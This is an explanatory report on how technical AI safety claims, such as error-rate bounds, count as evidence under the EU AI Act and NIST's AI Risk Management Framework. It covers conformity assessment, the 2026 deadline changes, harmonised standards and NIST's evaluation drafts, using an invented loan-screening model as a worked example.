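# Technical AI safety claims as evidence under the NIST AI Risk Management Framework and the EU AI Act

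## The two frameworks and the parts of a technical safety claim

A technical safety claim is a statement that an AI system has a particular property, within a stated scope and under stated assumptions, supported by a test, a proof, a statistical bound or a record. Developers and researchers now offer such claims to regulators, auditors and customers as evidence that a system meets the rules for AI. They often refer to two frameworks. The EU AI Act is a binding European Union regulation, enforceable with fines. The AI Risk Management Framework is a voluntary guide from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US agency for measurement methods and technical standards.

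The Act calls for an "appropriate" level of accuracy and NIST for a system that is "valid and reliable", but neither text is a test specification. If an engineer shows that a model made 20 mistakes on 1,500 files, someone still has to argue that this result satisfies the legal or managerial wording, and that argument can be good, weak or missing.

### High-risk systems and their duties

The AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, entered into force on 1 August 2024. It bans a short list of practices and places its heaviest remaining requirements on high-risk systems. A system can be high-risk because of its use or because of the product it belongs to. Annex III lists sensitive uses, including biometrics, education, recruitment and access to essential services. Annex I lists EU product-safety laws. A system is high-risk under Annex I if it is a product covered by one of those laws, or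 a safety component of such a product, and the law requires a third-party assessment of the product. The European Commission's *AI Act* page gives credit scoring that can prevent a citizen from getting a loan as an example of a high-risk use. Leaseurope's *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026), a notice from the leasing industry's European federation, also treats scoring people's creditworthiness as high-risk.

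Most of the duties fall on the provider, which develops a system or places it on the market. The deployer, which uses the system, has fewer duties. Technical claims usually address the following provisions.

| Provision | What the provider must do |
|---|---|
| Article 9, risk management | Identify and estimate risks throughout the system's life, act on them, and bring the residual risk of each hazard and of the whole system down to an acceptable level |
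| Article 10, data | Train, validate and test on data sets that meet quality criteria, and look for and correct harmful bias in them |
| Article 11 and Annex IV, documentation | Keep a technical file that demonstrates compliance and gives authorities what they need to assess it |
| Article 12, logging | Build the system so that it can record events automatically over its lifetime |
| Article 13, transparency | Give deployers instructions clear enough for them to interpret the output and use it properly |
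| Article 14, human oversight | Design the system so that people can monitor it, override it and stop it while it runs |
| Article 15, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | Reach an appropriate level of all three and hold it throughout the system's life |
| Article 17, quality management | Run a documented system of policies, procedures and responsibilities |
| Article 72, post-market monitoring | Collect and analyse data on how the system performs after sale, following a written plan |

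Articles 9 to 15 of the EU AI Act set requirements for the system, although Articles 9 and 11 mostly describe work that people do around it. Articles 17 and 72 concern the organisation. A measurement of a model's errors therefore cannot show, for example, that a company has a working procedure for reporting serious incidents.

The Act's wording is also mostly qualitative. It sets no maximum error rate for a hiring tool and no minimum for robustness. It comes closest to a statistical requirement in *Article 9* (the European Commission's online text), which requires providers to test a system before it goes on the market, against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit its intended purpose. The provider therefore chooses the threshold, but must do so before testing. A team that runs the test, sees an error rate of 1.9% and then announces a limit of 2% has set the limit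 too late, however sound its statistics.

### The dates after the 2026 amendment

The high-risk duties do not apply yet. Under the original Act, they would have started on 2 August 2026 for Annex III uses and on 2 August 2027 for Annex I products. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The reason given in its recitals is the late arrival of technical standards, guidance and national authorities. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026), the EU published the amendment on 24 July 2026. It took effect on 27 July, six days before the original Annex III date.

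Many papers from 2025 and 2026 give 2 August 2026 as the start date for high-risk duties. Most were correct when written. The Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Conformity Assessment Guide* (2025), for instance, came out fifteen months before the change. Official pages can also be out of date. The *Article 43* page in the European Commission's online edition of the Act carries a notice that the displayed text does not yet reflect the amendment. The law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows the changes within the text of the Act.

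The postponement covers Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's Chapter III, which contain the rules for classifying systems as high-risk, the requirements for those systems, and the obligations of their providers and deployers. Article 72, on post-market monitoring, is in a different chapter, and the amendment does not explicitly postpone it. But the article applies only to high-risk systems, and the rules that determine which systems are high-risk do not apply yet, so the natural reading is that post-market monitoring is postponed too.

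A second timing rule may matter more in practice. Systems already on the market when the duties begin come under them only if their design changes significantly afterwards. If one unit was lawfully sold before that date, later units of the same type and model are also exempt as long as the design stays the same. A lending model first sold in November 2027 could therefore run for years without its provider ever having to produce an Article 15 file. The exception is systems intended for public authorities, which must comply by 2 August 2030.

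The content of the duties has also changed in minor ways. Smaller companies may submit a simplified technical file, and the scale of a quality management system may match the size of the provider, though the required rigour stays the same. A system that meets the relevant conditions of the EU's Cyber Resilience Act counts as meeting the cybersecurity part of Article 15. For many Annex I products, the Commission must specify by 2 August 2027 where existing product law already protects people equally well, so that parts of the AI Act's duties can no longer apply. In a complaint about overregulation, Raposo (2026), *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and argues that Brussels mainly bought itself time. For Annex III systems, evidence prepared for Articles 9 to 15 as they stood in 2024 is therefore still roughly what the Act requires.

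General-purpose AI models, such as the large language models behind chatbots, have a separate timetable. The timeline in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) gives 2 August 2025 as the date their chapter of the Act starts to apply and 2 August 2026 as the start of enforcement, when the Commission gained its powers over their providers.

### Two routes through conformity assessment

Before a high-risk system goes on sale or into use, its provider must complete a conformity assessment, the procedure for showing that the system meets the requirements. The Act has two such procedures, and technical evidence plays a very different role in each.

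Under the internal control procedure in Annex VI, the provider verifies that its quality management system satisfies Article 17, examines its technical documentation against the requirements for the system, and verifies that the design process and monitoring plan match that documentation. No outside party takes part, so the provider both produces the evidence and decides whether it is enough.

Under the European Commission's *Annex VII*, a notified body, which is an independent organisation designated by a member state, examines both the quality management system and the technical file. It can demand more evidence or further tests, and if the provider's tests do not satisfy it, it must carry out adequate tests itself. Where its task requires, it gets full access to the training, validation and testing data. It gets access to the trained model and its parameters only on a reasoned request,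 after every other reasonable way of verifying conformity has proved insufficient. The notified body then either issues a certificate (here a legal document) or refuses and gives detailed reasons. Periodic audits follow.

The choice of route depends on the kind of system:

- Biometric systems, the first entry in Annex III, can take either route if the provider has applied harmonised standards, which are European standards that carry a legal presumption of conformity, or the Commission's own common specifications. Where neither exists, or where the provider has applied them only in part, the notified body is compulsory.
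- The other Annex III uses, including education, employment, credit, policing and migration, go through internal control. The European Commission has the power to move them to the notified-body route later.
- Products under Section A of Annex I, such as medical devices and toys, follow the assessment procedure of their own product law, and the AI Act's requirements become part of it. The same holds if the product also falls under an Annex III use.
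- Products under Section B of Annex I, such as cars, aircraft and, since the 2026 amendment, machinery, stay almost entirely under their own sector's law. The AI requirements reach them only as that law absorbs them.

For most stand-alone high-risk systems, nobody outside the company has to examine a technical claim before the system is in use. National market surveillance authorities can investigate later, and the Commission's AI Office takes their place for many systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model. This makes the quality of the original argument more important, because whoever eventually tests it may do so years after the engineers have moved on, and probably after something has gone wrong.

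A substantial modification restarts the process. A later change is substantial if the first assessment did not plan for it and it affects the system's compliance or intended purpose. For systems that keep learning after sale, changes that the provider determined in advance and documented at the first assessment do not count as substantial modifications.

### NIST's four functions

NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) sorts the work of managing AI risk into four functions, which divide into 72 numbered subcategories. Each subcategory describes an outcome that an organisation might aim for. In the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, Congress directed NIST to develop the framework, which NIST offers to organisations of any size in any sector. It has no high-risk category, no deadline and no procedure to complete before sale.

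Govern, the first function, covers an organisation's policies, training and lines of responsibility, including who among senior leaders is accountable for decisions about risk. In Map, the organisation identifies what a system is for, whom it may affect and what could go wrong in the setting where people will use it. Measure covers the tests and metrics used to assess those risks. Manage covers the decision whether to deploy the system, incident response, the documentation of residual risk and the means to switch the system off.

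Technical claims fall mostly under the Measure function, especially its second category. Under Measure 2.3, performance should be "demonstrated for conditions similar to deployment setting(s)". Under Measure 2.5, the system should be "demonstrated to be valid and reliable", and the organisation should document how far the results apply beyond the conditions of development. Measure 2.6 covers safety and includes the condition that the system's "residual negative risk does not exceed the risk tolerance".

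The NIST framework "does not prescribe risk tolerance". Each organisation sets its own, as a number or a judgement, subject to applicable law, and should document it under Map 1.5. Two lenders could therefore run the same test on the same model, get the same error rate, and correctly reach opposite conclusions under Measure 2.6, which depends on that tolerance.

NIST also states that the framework's actions are not a checklist, and that an organisation may pick some subcategories and leave others. NIST does not certify anyone, so a company that describes its product as "certified under the NIST AI RMF" may have bought a certificate from a private firm, but did not receive one from NIST. A paper claiming to "satisfy" Measure 2.5 has therefore usually satisfied its own authors' reading of it. The framework still has some value as a target for evidence, and some US state law gives weight to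 following it. A revised version is in progress, according to a notice on NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023).

### Taking a claim apart

Suppose a company sells a model that screens applications for consumer loans. The model rejects some applicants automatically and passes the others to a loan officer. The company states that, with 95% confidence, the model wrongly rejects at most 2% of acceptable applicants. To test this, it took 1,500 application files that two senior loan officers had read in full and judged acceptable, and ran the model on them. The model rejected 20 of the 1,500, or 1.3%. (The company and all its figures are invented.)

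The property is the rate of wrong rejections, meaning how often the model rejects people who would have repaid. Nobody can observe this directly, because a person who gets no loan has nothing to repay. The company instead measures how often the model disagrees with two experienced officers. That may be a reasonable substitute, but it is a different property, and if the officers share a prejudice with the model, their agreement will count as a success.

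The claim covers only one version of the model, with one cut-off score, on loans up to €20,000, for applicants in one country, on files from 2026. It gives no error bound outside those limits, so a bank that uses the same software for mortgages has none. NIST notes more generally that risks measured in a laboratory or other controlled setting may differ from those that emerge in real use.

The result from the 1,500 files applies to other applicants only if three assumptions hold. The company must have drawn the files at random from the acceptable applications within the scope, the errors must be independent, and future applicants must resemble past ones. The test doesn't check any of these assumptions. A rise in unemployment could make the last one false within a few months, and the original report would not show it.

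Confidence has a precise and rather narrow meaning here. If the true rate of wrong rejections were exactly 2%, the probability of seeing 20 or fewer among 1,500 independent files would be

P(X ≤ 20) = Σₖ₌₀²⁰ C(1500, k) · 0.02ᵏ · 0.98¹⁵⁰⁰⁻ᵏ ≈ 0.03.

The probability is even smaller for any higher rate. Since 0.03 is below 0.05, the company can rule out rates of 2% and above at the 95% level. This means that the method, if used repeatedly on fresh samples, would produce a bound that is too low at most one time in twenty. It does not mean that the model treats 95% of applicants correctly, and it does not account for the chance that an assumption is false, which is probably the larger worry in a case like this.

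Finally, someone who did not produce the result has to check it. In the example, the company chose the files, hired the officers, ran the model and did the arithmetic, and even an honest team can drift towards choosing easy files. If an outsider repeated the work and got the same 20 rejections, others would have more reason to rely on the number. Measure 1.3 of the NIST framework therefore asks for assessors who are independent, or at least were not front-line developers of the system.

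The claim omits how the wrong rejections are distributed among applicants. Suppose 50 of the 1,500 files came from applicants under 25, and 10 of the 20 wrong rejections were in that group. The model then wrongly rejects 20% of acceptable young applicants and 0.7% of everyone else. The company's claim is still true because it is only about the average.

### Relevant, evidence, or discharge

Companies and researchers often link technical results to the law with a crosswalk, a table that pairs features or controls with legal provisions. A row might read "error-rate bound: Article 15", which could mean any of three things that differ greatly in strength.

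At the weakest, the result is relevant to the duty, meaning that someone carrying out the duty would want to know it. The loan company's bound is relevant to Article 10 because wrong rejections are one of the harms biased data can cause. But the bound is an average over all applicants, so it cannot show who bears the errors, as the figures for the under-25s demonstrate. The bound is also relevant to Article 14, because the people responsible for oversight can use it to estimate how many wrong rejections to expect. It does not show that they could catch one, and in this design they could not, because the rejected files never reach a loan officer.

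A result is evidence for a duty if, granting the result's assumptions, it makes the system more likely to meet that duty in its intended use. The bound is evidence for the accuracy part of Article 15 and for Measure 2.5. If the company fixed the 2% limit before the test, the bound is also evidence that it tested as Article 9 requires. Evidence can be strong or weak, and other evidence can outweigh it. The bound leaves open whether 2% is an appropriate rate for a product that decides who gets credit, how often the model passes applicants it should have rejected, and whether someone could fool it with a doctored payslip.

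A duty is discharged when it requires nothing more. Technical results seldom achieve this alone, and they come close only when the duty names a definite act. For example, Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires providers to declare the system's accuracy levels and metrics in the instructions for use. A provider that publishes its measured accuracy and the metric there has met that paragraph's requirement for accuracy. However, the duty is discharged by publishing the result, and the rest of Article 15 still applies. No technical bound can discharge Article 9, because somebody must judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable, and a number can only inform that judgement. NIST's framework imposes no duties, so an organisation can at most report that it has achieved an outcome, such as documenting test sets and metrics under Measure 2.1.

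A crosswalk can be accurate in every row and still mislead if it lists evidence as relevant to a requirement and the reader concludes that the requirement has been met. Verbs such as "supports", "addresses" and "aligns with" make this misreading easy. A stronger verb in a technical paper would not settle whether the requirement has been met. For the loan model, the provider decides that first, under internal control, and an authority or a court may later disagree.

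A mapping can also weaken over time. If the company retrains its model in March, the bound describes a version it no longer sells. The old test is still relevant as a baseline, but it is evidence about the new version only to the extent that the company can show that retraining did not change the error rate. If the retraining amounts to a substantial modification, the company needs a new conformity assessment, with evidence about the retrained model.

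## European harmonised standards and what they require as evidence

EU product laws usually state what a product must achieve and leave the technical detail to European standards. The AI Act follows this pattern, which dates from 1985. Harmonised standards are meant to turn phrases such as "an appropriate level of accuracy" into requirements that a provider can test and an authority can check. With a complete set, the loan company in the example above might look up which error rates to measure, how to draw its test files and what to record. As of December 2026, only one standard, EN 18286, has legal effect, and it covers how a company manages its work rather than how its model behaves.

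### How a standard acquires legal effect

A harmonised standard starts with a formal request from the European Commission. In 2023, before the Act was final, the Commission sent its first request for AI standards to CEN and CENELEC, two private bodies whose members are Europe's national standards organisations. It revised the request in 2025. The Commission's *General FAQ* on the standards lists ten areas, including risk management, data sets, logging, human oversight, accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity and quality management.

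CEN and CENELEC assigned the drafting of the standards to their Joint Technical Committee 21 (JTC 21), set up in June 2021. Experts join it through their national standards organisations. European Commission officials attend the meetings but neither draft nor vote. In February 2026, the Commission told the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, that seven officials were registered with the committee, mainly to explain the law to the experts and catch problems early.

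A finished draft goes out for enquiry, in which the national organisations vote and comment. For the quality management standard, this stage ran from 30 October 2025 to 22 January 2026, according to Adam Leon Smith, in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*. A second, formal vote normally follows, but in October 2025 CEN and CENELEC decided to skip it for delayed AI standards whenever the enquiry was positive. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) calls this an exceptional and temporary measure and says the committee will deal with comments from the enquiry in the next version.

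The law firm CMS reports that several members of the technical committee warned that the faster procedure could undermine consensus. For example, if a national body objects that a robustness test is too weak and the draft passes anyway, that test could become the official route to compliance until someone revises it. EN 18286 still seems to have had a formal vote, since iTeh Standards' catalogue entry, *Artificial intelligence* (2026), records one that closed on 11 June 2026.

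A standard published by CEN and CENELEC has no effect under the Act until the Commission publishes a reference to it in the Official Journal. The Commission first reviews the text against the law and its own request. If satisfied, it publishes the reference with an annex that maps the Act's requirements to the standard's clauses. The European Parliament or a member state can object later, and the Commission must then decide whether to keep, restrict or withdraw the reference.

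Once the reference appears, a system that conforms to the cited standard is presumed under Article 40 to meet the requirements the standard covers, and an authority that disagrees has to prove its case. The provider still needs evidence. The loan company, for example, would have to show that it did what the clauses prescribe, rather than argue, as it must without a standard, that its metric, its sample and its 2% limit add up to appropriate accuracy. The presumption covers only the requirements that the clauses address, so conforming to a standard on accuracy metrics would not create a presumption that the system meets the requirement on resistance to attack.

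Providers may ignore harmonised standards and show compliance in another way. As a fallback, Article 41 lets the Commission write "common specifications" itself if the standards bodies refuse a request, deliver late or deliver something inadequate, and no suitable reference is in the Official Journal. These specifications carry the same presumption of conformity but leave providers less freedom, because a provider that does not follow them must justify that its own solution is at least equivalent. In its February reply, the Commission said it had no plans to write any. It was considering guidance to fill the gaps, and would reconsider common specifications if the finished standards were inadequate.

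### The drafts in December 2026

The first standard to complete the process is EN 18286:2026, on quality management. According to the policy tracker Digital Policy Alert, it was adopted on 12 July 2026 and cited in the Official Journal on 14 October, through Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274. Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg's standards authority, gives the numbers and titles of the other standards as of July. CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026) and *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), which covers logging, both went to enquiry in May, according to their draft texts. In the table, "prEN" marks a draft European standard.

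| Subject | Document | Latest known stage |
|---|---|---|
| Quality management | EN 18286:2026 | In the Official Journal since 14 October 2026 |
| Risk management | prEN 18228 | Enquiry, May 2026 |
| Logging | prEN 18229-1 | Enquiry, May 2026; under approval in September |
| Transparency | prEN 18229-2 | In development, July 2026 |
| Human oversight | prEN 18229-3 | In development, July 2026 |
| Accuracy and robustness | No general draft on the Luxembourg list; prEN 18281 covers the accuracy of computer vision | In development, July 2026 |
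| Cybersecurity | prEN 18282 | In development, July 2026 |
| Bias | prEN 18283 | In development, July 2026 |
| Data quality and governance | prEN 18284 | In development, July 2026 |
| Conformity assessment | prEN 18285 | In development, July 2026 |

The row on accuracy and robustness matters most for technical claims, and it is the least clear. Some overviews list 18229-2 as a standard on accuracy and robustness, but the Luxembourg sheet lists it as one on transparency. The sheet names only the major projects, so there may be a general draft that it omits. Either way, a company with a statistical bound on its model's errors has no cited standard against which to assess that bound.

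EN 18286 took almost nine months to go from the end of its enquiry to the Official Journal. At that pace, the risk management standard would get there in spring 2027, well before the Annex III duties begin that December. The drafts that had not reached enquiry by summer 2026 have much less time.

ISO and IEC are also writing an international standard on AI system logging, ISO/IEC 24970, which was a final draft in September 2026. Only a European standard with a reference in the Official Journal creates a presumption of conformity, so completing ISO/IEC 24970 will not create one. European bodies can, however, adopt an international standard in full or refer to it in one of their own. A planned guide to how the standards fit together will not create a presumption either, and StandICT.eu's *Overview and architecture of standards in support of the EU AI Act* describes it as purely informative.

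EN 18286 changes rather little for evidence about a model's behaviour, though CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announces that the standard "changes everything". EN 18286 serves Article 17, on quality management. The European Commission's 2025 request describes the presumption under Article 40 as covering only Articles 9 to 15, though the Commission plainly treats quality management as a matter for harmonised standards. A provider relying on EN 18286 should read the annex to the citation before assuming how much it covers.

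### Why an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate is not enough

The Commission examined whether an existing international standard, ISO/IEC 42001, could serve for Article 17 and ruled it unsuitable. The standard, published in 2023, covers how to manage AI within an organisation, and private firms certify companies against it. In its reply to the Ombudsman, the Commission gave two reasons for rejecting it: ISO/IEC 42001 and the Act differ fundamentally in what they mean by "risk", and their management systems have different aims.

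ISO's general standard on risk management and the AI Act use the same vocabulary, so it is easy to miss that they define risk differently. The ISO standard defines it as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, meaning the organisation's own objectives. The AI Act defines it as the combination of the probability and severity of harm, meaning harm to people's health, safety or fundamental rights. A lender that wrongly rejects a loan application loses a little interest and may find another customer the same day, so a risk management system built around the lender's objectives could rank the error as minor even though the applicant may lose a flat.

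*Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, a brief from the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, calls for new standards that address risks to people, cover the AI system itself and not only the organisation behind it, and are specific enough for someone to check.

Under the Commission's checklist for reviewing finished standards, a standard should likewise be clear enough to leave no room for arbitrary choices. Its tests should be reproducible and show compliance in an objectively verifiable way. Its requirements should concern the design and properties of the product, not the competence or resources of the company that makes it. EN 18286 fits this last criterion badly, which is hard to avoid because Article 17 is itself about the company. When about a dozen officials applied the checklist to all the drafts in February 2025, they found problems with the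 level of detail in the technical requirements and with the standards' structure, scope and relationship to one another.

A management-system certificate therefore shows less than buyers may think. If the loan company holds an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, an auditor has found that it has policies, assigns responsibilities and reviews its work. The certificate doesn't give the model's error rate or create a presumption of conformity under the Act. It can still save effort. *BS EN 18286:2026*, a page on the new standard from the British standards body BSI, says companies that already use ISO/IEC 42001 can map the Act's obligations onto their existing system. But even a company that fully complies with EN 18286 must show separately that its product meets Articles 9 to 15.

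A technical certificate concerns a property of the system, and its method may be reproducible, but a good method does not by itself create a presumption of conformity. Until a harmonised standard cited in the Official Journal prescribes that method, or sets a requirement the method demonstrably satisfies, the provider must make its own argument for conformity, with the certificate as one piece of evidence. The standards may require a different metric or different records from those the provider used. Anyone designing such a test now would do well to keep the raw results, so that they can compute another metric later.

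### One mapping, followed through Article 15

While the official standards are unfinished, researchers have tried to specify what evidence is needed. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen et al., 2025) breaks the Act's duties for high-risk systems into 11 requirements, 48 sub-requirements and 66 verification activities. Seven requirements come from the principles in the EU's 2019 ethics guidelines for AI. The other four are quality management, risk management, technical documentation and record-keeping. The paper cites a source for each activity, such as an ISO standard, an audit manual or a research paper.

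The mapping sorts the activities into controls, which check a process, document or safeguard, and tests, which measure how something behaves. It also records whether each activity concerns the data, the model, the organisation's processes or the final product. According to the paper's tables, 53 of the 66 activities are controls and 13 are tests, so a provider could complete most of the list without running the model.

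Article 15, on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, has the largest share of tests. Buscemi and colleagues divide it into four sub-requirements with seven activities and apply the mapping to a system under study at the Swedish truck maker Scania. The system uses machine learning to detect cyberattacks on a vehicle's internal network.

| Sub-requirement | Activity | What the Scania case records |
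|---|---|---|
| Resilience and reliability | Stress testing (test) | Baseline models ran under heavy simulated network traffic |
| | Drift detection (test) | Watch for changes in traffic, for example after a firmware update, and trigger retraining or review |
| | Chaos engineering, meaning deliberate fault injection (test) | No entry |
| | Fail-over (control) | Fall back to simple rules or human monitoring if the model fails or its confidence drops |
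| Robustness to attacks | Red teaming (test) | The team attacked the system with synthetic attacks, including manipulated clock-synchronisation messages |
| Fallback | Human fallback (control) | Low-confidence detections raise an alert for a person to verify |
| Accuracy and uncertainty | Calibration (test) | Performance metrics include confidence intervals, and engineers can adjust the thresholds |

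The breakdown shows how many kinds of evidence a single article calls for. A red-teaming report doesn't measure drift, and neither red-teaming nor drift measurements show whether the fallback works. An auditor who received only the stress-test results could use the table to request the rest.

The case study is much weaker as a measure of compliance. It gives no detection rate, false-alarm rate or pass mark for any of the seven activities. Some entries, such as the simulated attacks, report finished work, while those for drift and fail-over read as instructions for future work. A regulator could not tell from the table how well the system performs or whether that is good enough.

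The mapping also treats accuracy oddly. Its only activity for accuracy under Article 15 is calibration, which checks whether the model's confidence scores match its results. A detector that is 60% sure of each verdict and right 60% of the time is perfectly calibrated but too inaccurate to use in a truck. The mapping does include accuracy figures under technical documentation, where the loan company's bound would fit best. Article 15 also requires measures against feedback loops in systems that keep learning after sale, but the mapping has no activity for these under that article. The article names specific attacks, such as the poisoning of training data, and the mapping assigns all of them to red teaming.

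Buscemi and colleagues provisionally classify the detector as high-risk because it affects safety-critical vehicle functions. But vehicles fall under Section B of Annex I, so the Act's requirements would apply to the detector mainly through vehicle law. The example still shows how to organise evidence, but it should not be read as an Article 15 assessment that Scania had to carry out. The paper describes its mapping as neither prescriptive nor exhaustive, and the mapping carries no presumption of conformity.

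### Continuous assessment under ETSI TS 104 008

Most of these activities produce results that can become outdated. ETSI, the third recognised European standards organisation, addresses this in TS 104 008, a technical specification for continuous conformity assessment based on auditing. It involves translating requirements into measurable criteria, collecting evidence from the system as it runs, and repeating the assessment regularly or after a change. The loan company, for example, could recalculate the rate of wrong rejections on newly reviewed files each month and after the March retraining, with an alert if the bound rises above 2%.

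The specification gives no presumption of conformity, for procedural reasons. The Commission addressed its request for standards on high-risk AI to CEN and CENELEC, not to ETSI. Only a European standard written at the Commission's request can become a harmonised standard, and a technical specification is a different kind of document. The Official Journal also contains no reference to the specification under the AI Act.

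A provider can still use the method, most obviously for post-market monitoring under Article 72, but it does not replace the conformity assessment before sale. Frequent repetition also does not fix a bad metric, such as agreement with loan officers who share the model's bias.

### Whether standards bodies may decide what is acceptable

Much of a standard on accuracy is engineering. Experts can decide how to calculate an error rate or report a confidence interval without judging what lenders owe their applicants. Setting a maximum rate of wrong rejections requires that judgment, because the limit determines how many creditworthy people may be denied a loan so that the lender can work faster.

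The Commission's checklist makes it hard for a standard to set a numerical limit. A standard should leave no room for arbitrary choices, which favours stating a limit, but it should also avoid interpreting the law, and a limit would interpret the word "appropriate". Drafters can avoid this conflict by requiring each provider to choose and justify its own threshold, much as Article 9 does. However, this returns the value judgement from the committee to the provider, which has the most to gain from a lenient threshold.

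Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate influence in Brussels, objects to leaving such choices to JTC 21. Its complaint to the Ombudsman relies on two judgments of the EU's Court of Justice. In *James Elliott Construction* (2016), the Court treated harmonised standards as part of EU law. In *Public.Resource.Org* (2024), it found an overriding public interest in access to them. The group argues that rules with this status, which affect fundamental rights, need an open and balanced process. It says a few large companies dominate the work and the public cannot see the minutes or the experts' affiliations. It wants both published and wants consultants to name their clients.

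The Commission replies that writing technical specifications requires people with technical expertise, and that companies are their main users. It also cites its own review, the right of Parliament and member states to object formally, and the public enquiry, in which anyone can comment on a draft. The European Commission's earlier *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025) stressed that transparency is part of the standards bodies' code of conduct. But the code also bars participants from revealing who else attended a meeting when they use information from outside the official minutes.

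There is little evidence on the balance of interests. A 2025 questionnaire within JTC 21 found that civil society, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of the experts. The Commission holds no official statistics, and "independents" may include consultants with industry clients, which the complaint wants disclosed. Headcounts are also a poor measure of influence in a process that takes years of unpaid meetings. However, the group drafting the standards on risk and quality management has a convenor from Small Business Standards, an association that represents small firms, not large technology companies. CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026) quotes the consumer body ANEC, which worked on EN 18286 from the beginning and pressed for clear requirements.

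The Commission's legal argument is stronger on secrecy than on thresholds. The Commission argues that a draft standard has no legal effect until it is cited, so the Court's ruling on access does not extend to drafts or minutes. The Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, answered in April 2026, in a letter published as *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, that the Court had not decided whether the public interest in access might extend to those documents too. On 27 November, she asked the Commission to make the standards' development more transparent, according to the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

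Publishing the minutes would show who proposed a given limit and who resisted it, but would not give the committee the authority to set one. The Commission's reply does not give it that authority either, because the Commission also says it may not interfere with a standard's technical content as long as the text matches the law. If an acceptable error rate counts as technical content, a private committee chooses it and the Commission cannot substitute its own. If it counts as an interpretation of the law, it should not be in the standard under the checklist.

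## What NIST asks of measurements, and what following its framework is worth in law

NIST sets no pass marks for AI systems either. In 2026 it issued drafts on how to design an evaluation and how to document a model, and it publicised a mathematical argument about the limits of safeguards. Nobody has to follow any of this, but it matters to a company with a technical claim because buyers use NIST's vocabulary and Texas has written NIST's guidance into a legal defence.

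### Building an evaluation around its purpose

NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (AI 200-2, 2026) is a draft that was open for comment until 6 October. TEVV stands for test, evaluation, verification and validation, NIST's collective name for measuring AI systems. The draft gives organisations a four-stage method for designing their own tests rather than a standard set to run.

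Marks (2026), in *NIST Is Offering a New AI Evaluation Framework, Not Another Compliance Checklist*, names four stages. The organisation settles what it needs to know (articulate and organize), decides what to measure and how (define and construct), runs the tests (apply and measure), and works out what the results mean for its decision (synthesize and interrogate). The tests consist of Events and Tools, which produce data on Blocks, and the Blocks relate to the concepts the organisation wants to measure.

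The loan company could apply the method to its objective of not turning away people who would repay. In an illustrative sorting into Events, Tools and Blocks, one Block is the rate of wrong rejections, and another is the gap in that rate between age groups. The company already has one Event, the test on 1,500 files that two loan officers had judged acceptable. It now adds a second by lending small sums to a random sample of the applicants the model rejects and tracking who repays. The Tools are the sampling program and the repayment records.

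Suppose 10,000 people apply and the model rejects 2,000. The company lends to 100 of those 2,000, and 15 repay, which suggests that about 300 of the rejected applicants would have repaid. Suppose also, to keep the sum simple, that the officers grant the other 8,000 applications and 7,200 of those borrowers repay. The rate of wrong rejections is then

300 / (300 + 7,200) = 4%.

With only 100 trial loans, the estimate is rough, and its 95% interval runs from about 2.3% to 6.1%. Even the bottom of that range exceeds the 2% limit the company believed it had met. The first test missed this because the two officers evidently made some of the same mistakes as the model.

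NIST warns in the draft that benchmarks "often measure proxies contained in datasets" (quoted in Zhao 2026, *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*). Map 2.3 of its 2023 framework (reproduced by Digital Policy Alert) already covers "construct validation", which means checking that the measured quantity represents the thing of interest. NIST also holds that accuracy, robustness, safety and the other traits of a trustworthy system each need their own measurements, and that the right ones depend on context.

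Marks reports that the draft also cites Goodhart's law, which says that a measure can stop being a good one once people aim for it. If the loan company retrained its model until it agreed with the officers on every file, the score would be perfect, but the applicants whom the officers misjudge would still get no loan.

NIST covers benchmarks in a separate draft, AI 800-2, on automated tests of language models. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) describes the draft's three stages as choosing objectives and benchmarks, running the evaluation, and reporting the results. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices* reports that NIST also cautions there that benchmarks do not suit every need.

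Marks, a risk consultant, welcomes the flexibility of the TEVV-Athlon because it discourages firms from announcing that a system has "passed TEVV". But a company that sets its own objectives can leave out an inconvenient one, and the method does not require a lender to look at applicants under 25 or to pay for a lending trial. Buyers also cannot compare scores from vendors that designed different assessments. Marks suggests that anyone relying on a result should find out what the testers wanted to learn, why they chose those measurements, what assumptions affected the outcome and what they did not test. A vendor's report that does not say what was left untested is hard to use, even if the scores are good.

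NIST also plans a general standard on TEVV but still lists it as an outline. In the July 2025 outline, NIST notes that some characteristics may be testable in theory but infeasible to test in practice. A mortgage lending trial would be an example, because repayment takes decades.

### Documentation that stops at the model

*Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation* (Amironesei and Dunietz, 2026) offers templates that companies can use to publish their results. The document, AI 300-1, is a "zero draft", NIST's term for a text that it prepares and then hands to a standards body. NIST intends to submit it to the committee that represents the United States in ISO and IEC's work on AI, where NIST will be one of many participants. Conformity is voluntary, and "shall" marks only what a document must contain before its publisher can claim to conform.

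The default profile for models, a more detailed version of the basic template, has a place for most parts of a technical claim.

| What a company might publish | Field | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Which model it tested | Identifying descriptors | Required |
| Error rate and metric | Evaluation metrics and results | Recommended |
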